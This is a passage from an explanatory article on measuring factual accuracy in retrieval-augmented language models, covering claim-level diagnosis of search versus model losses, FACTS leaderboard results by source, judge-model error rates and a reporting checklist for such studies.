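The method also shows whether the search or the model lost the missing claims. Of every 100 claims in the reference answers, keyword search failed to find 26, and GPT-4 left out roughly 29 of the 74 it received. Search by meaning failed to find only about 17, but GPT-4 then left out about 33, so only about half of the extra claims found reached the user. With search by meaning, GPT-4 lost about twice as many claims as the search did, so there is now more to gain from improving how the model uses the passages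 than from improving the search.

Instructions can shift this balance. When Ru and colleagues told models to use more of the relevant material and ignore the rest, the share of retrieved reference claims that reached the answer rose from 59.2% to 63.7%. But incorrect claims taken from the passages also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1% of all claims.

They tested both search methods with four language models in a small factorial experiment. Better search raised the overall score by 2.4 to 3.9 points out of 100 in every model, so search method and model had nearly independent effects. But the models differ in size, data and all their training, and every test condition included retrieved documents, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of preference training or of retrieval itself. Testing two copies of one model, with and without preference training, would show which groups of claims the training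 changes.

To validate the method, people compared 280 pairs of answers. Its overall score correlated with their preferences at 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two human annotators and 0.48 for the best rival metric. Llama 3 70B was both the checker and one of the models under test, which is a weakness. It had the lowest rate of claims found in neither place, and a bias towards its own phrasing could have contributed to that. The models date from 2024, but the method has remained in use, including in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025).

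### Separate scores for memory, search and supplied documents

Google's FACTS suite divides factual accuracy by where the information comes from. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts, one of which covers questions about images. The other three are relevant here:

- Parametric has 2,104 short questions that the model answers from memory. Wikipedia contains all the answers, but five open models had failed every question.
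- Search has 1,884 questions, many of which require several facts. Every model uses the same search engine.
- Grounding supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer based only on it. A single unsupported claim fails the answer, and so does an evasive reply that avoids the request.

These are some of the results from December 2025:

| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: abstained | Search: correct | Search: abstained | Grounding: passed |
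|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 74.8% | 7.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 58.3% |

The separate scores show weaknesses that an average would hide. OpenAI's o3 scored about as well as GPT-5 on memory and search, but passed only about half as many grounding tasks. GPT-5 mini answered few of the memory questions correctly, but because it abstained on two-thirds of them, it gave wrong answers to only about 16%, compared with about 22% for Gemini 3 Pro.

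The suite's results don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because each part uses different questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.5% correctly from memory and 73.2% with search, but the 43-point gap doesn't measure the effect of search. Before the final selection of questions, Cheng and colleagues did test Gemini models of the time both ways on one group of search questions, and accuracy was 38% with search and 30% without. They later removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so comparing that model with and without search on the remaining questions would exaggerate the gain, as described above.

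The scores can't isolate the effect of preference training either, because much else may have changed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. In the newer model, the share of questions without a correct answer was 55% lower in Search and 36% lower in Parametric, which tests the model's memory. The grounding score, which measures adherence to a supplied document, dropped by 5.2 points, more than sampling error would explain.

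Grounding scores also depend on imperfect judges. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges and compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that GPT-5 rejected 27% of the answers that people considered grounded and accepted 32% of those they didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17% and accepted 51%. If those rates apply to every model, a real difference of 5 points between two models would appear as about 2. Both judges were also among the models evaluated, and ranked second and third in Grounding.

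The table is now a year old, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list many newer Gemini models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scores 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the company's general index because it hallucinates less and performs better as an agent. In November, Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported benchmark results in which Gemini 4 Carbon was the least likely to hallucinate. Both results compare finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of either intervention.

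A developer could turn part of the suite into a four-arm test by running the 890 public search questions on two copies of one model, each with the search tool on and off. With error rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between arms, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 4.6 points. The test could then confirm an interaction as large as Llama's −9.2, but not one as small as Qwen's −2.0.

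### Reporting checklist

A report that credits retrieval, preference training or their combination should give:

- the starting checkpoint and every training stage that separates the two copies
- what the labellers or reward model saw and rewarded, including any documents
- all four rates for correct, wrong, abstained, unsupported and harmful answers
- each intervention's effect with and without the other
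- the interaction in percentage points and as a ratio of odds, with margins
- how the evaluator chose the questions, and the results for each question set
- the number of training runs
- results with irrelevant documents and with documents known to contain the answer
- the length of answers and the number of claims in each arm
- the judge, its sources, and its agreement with people in each arm
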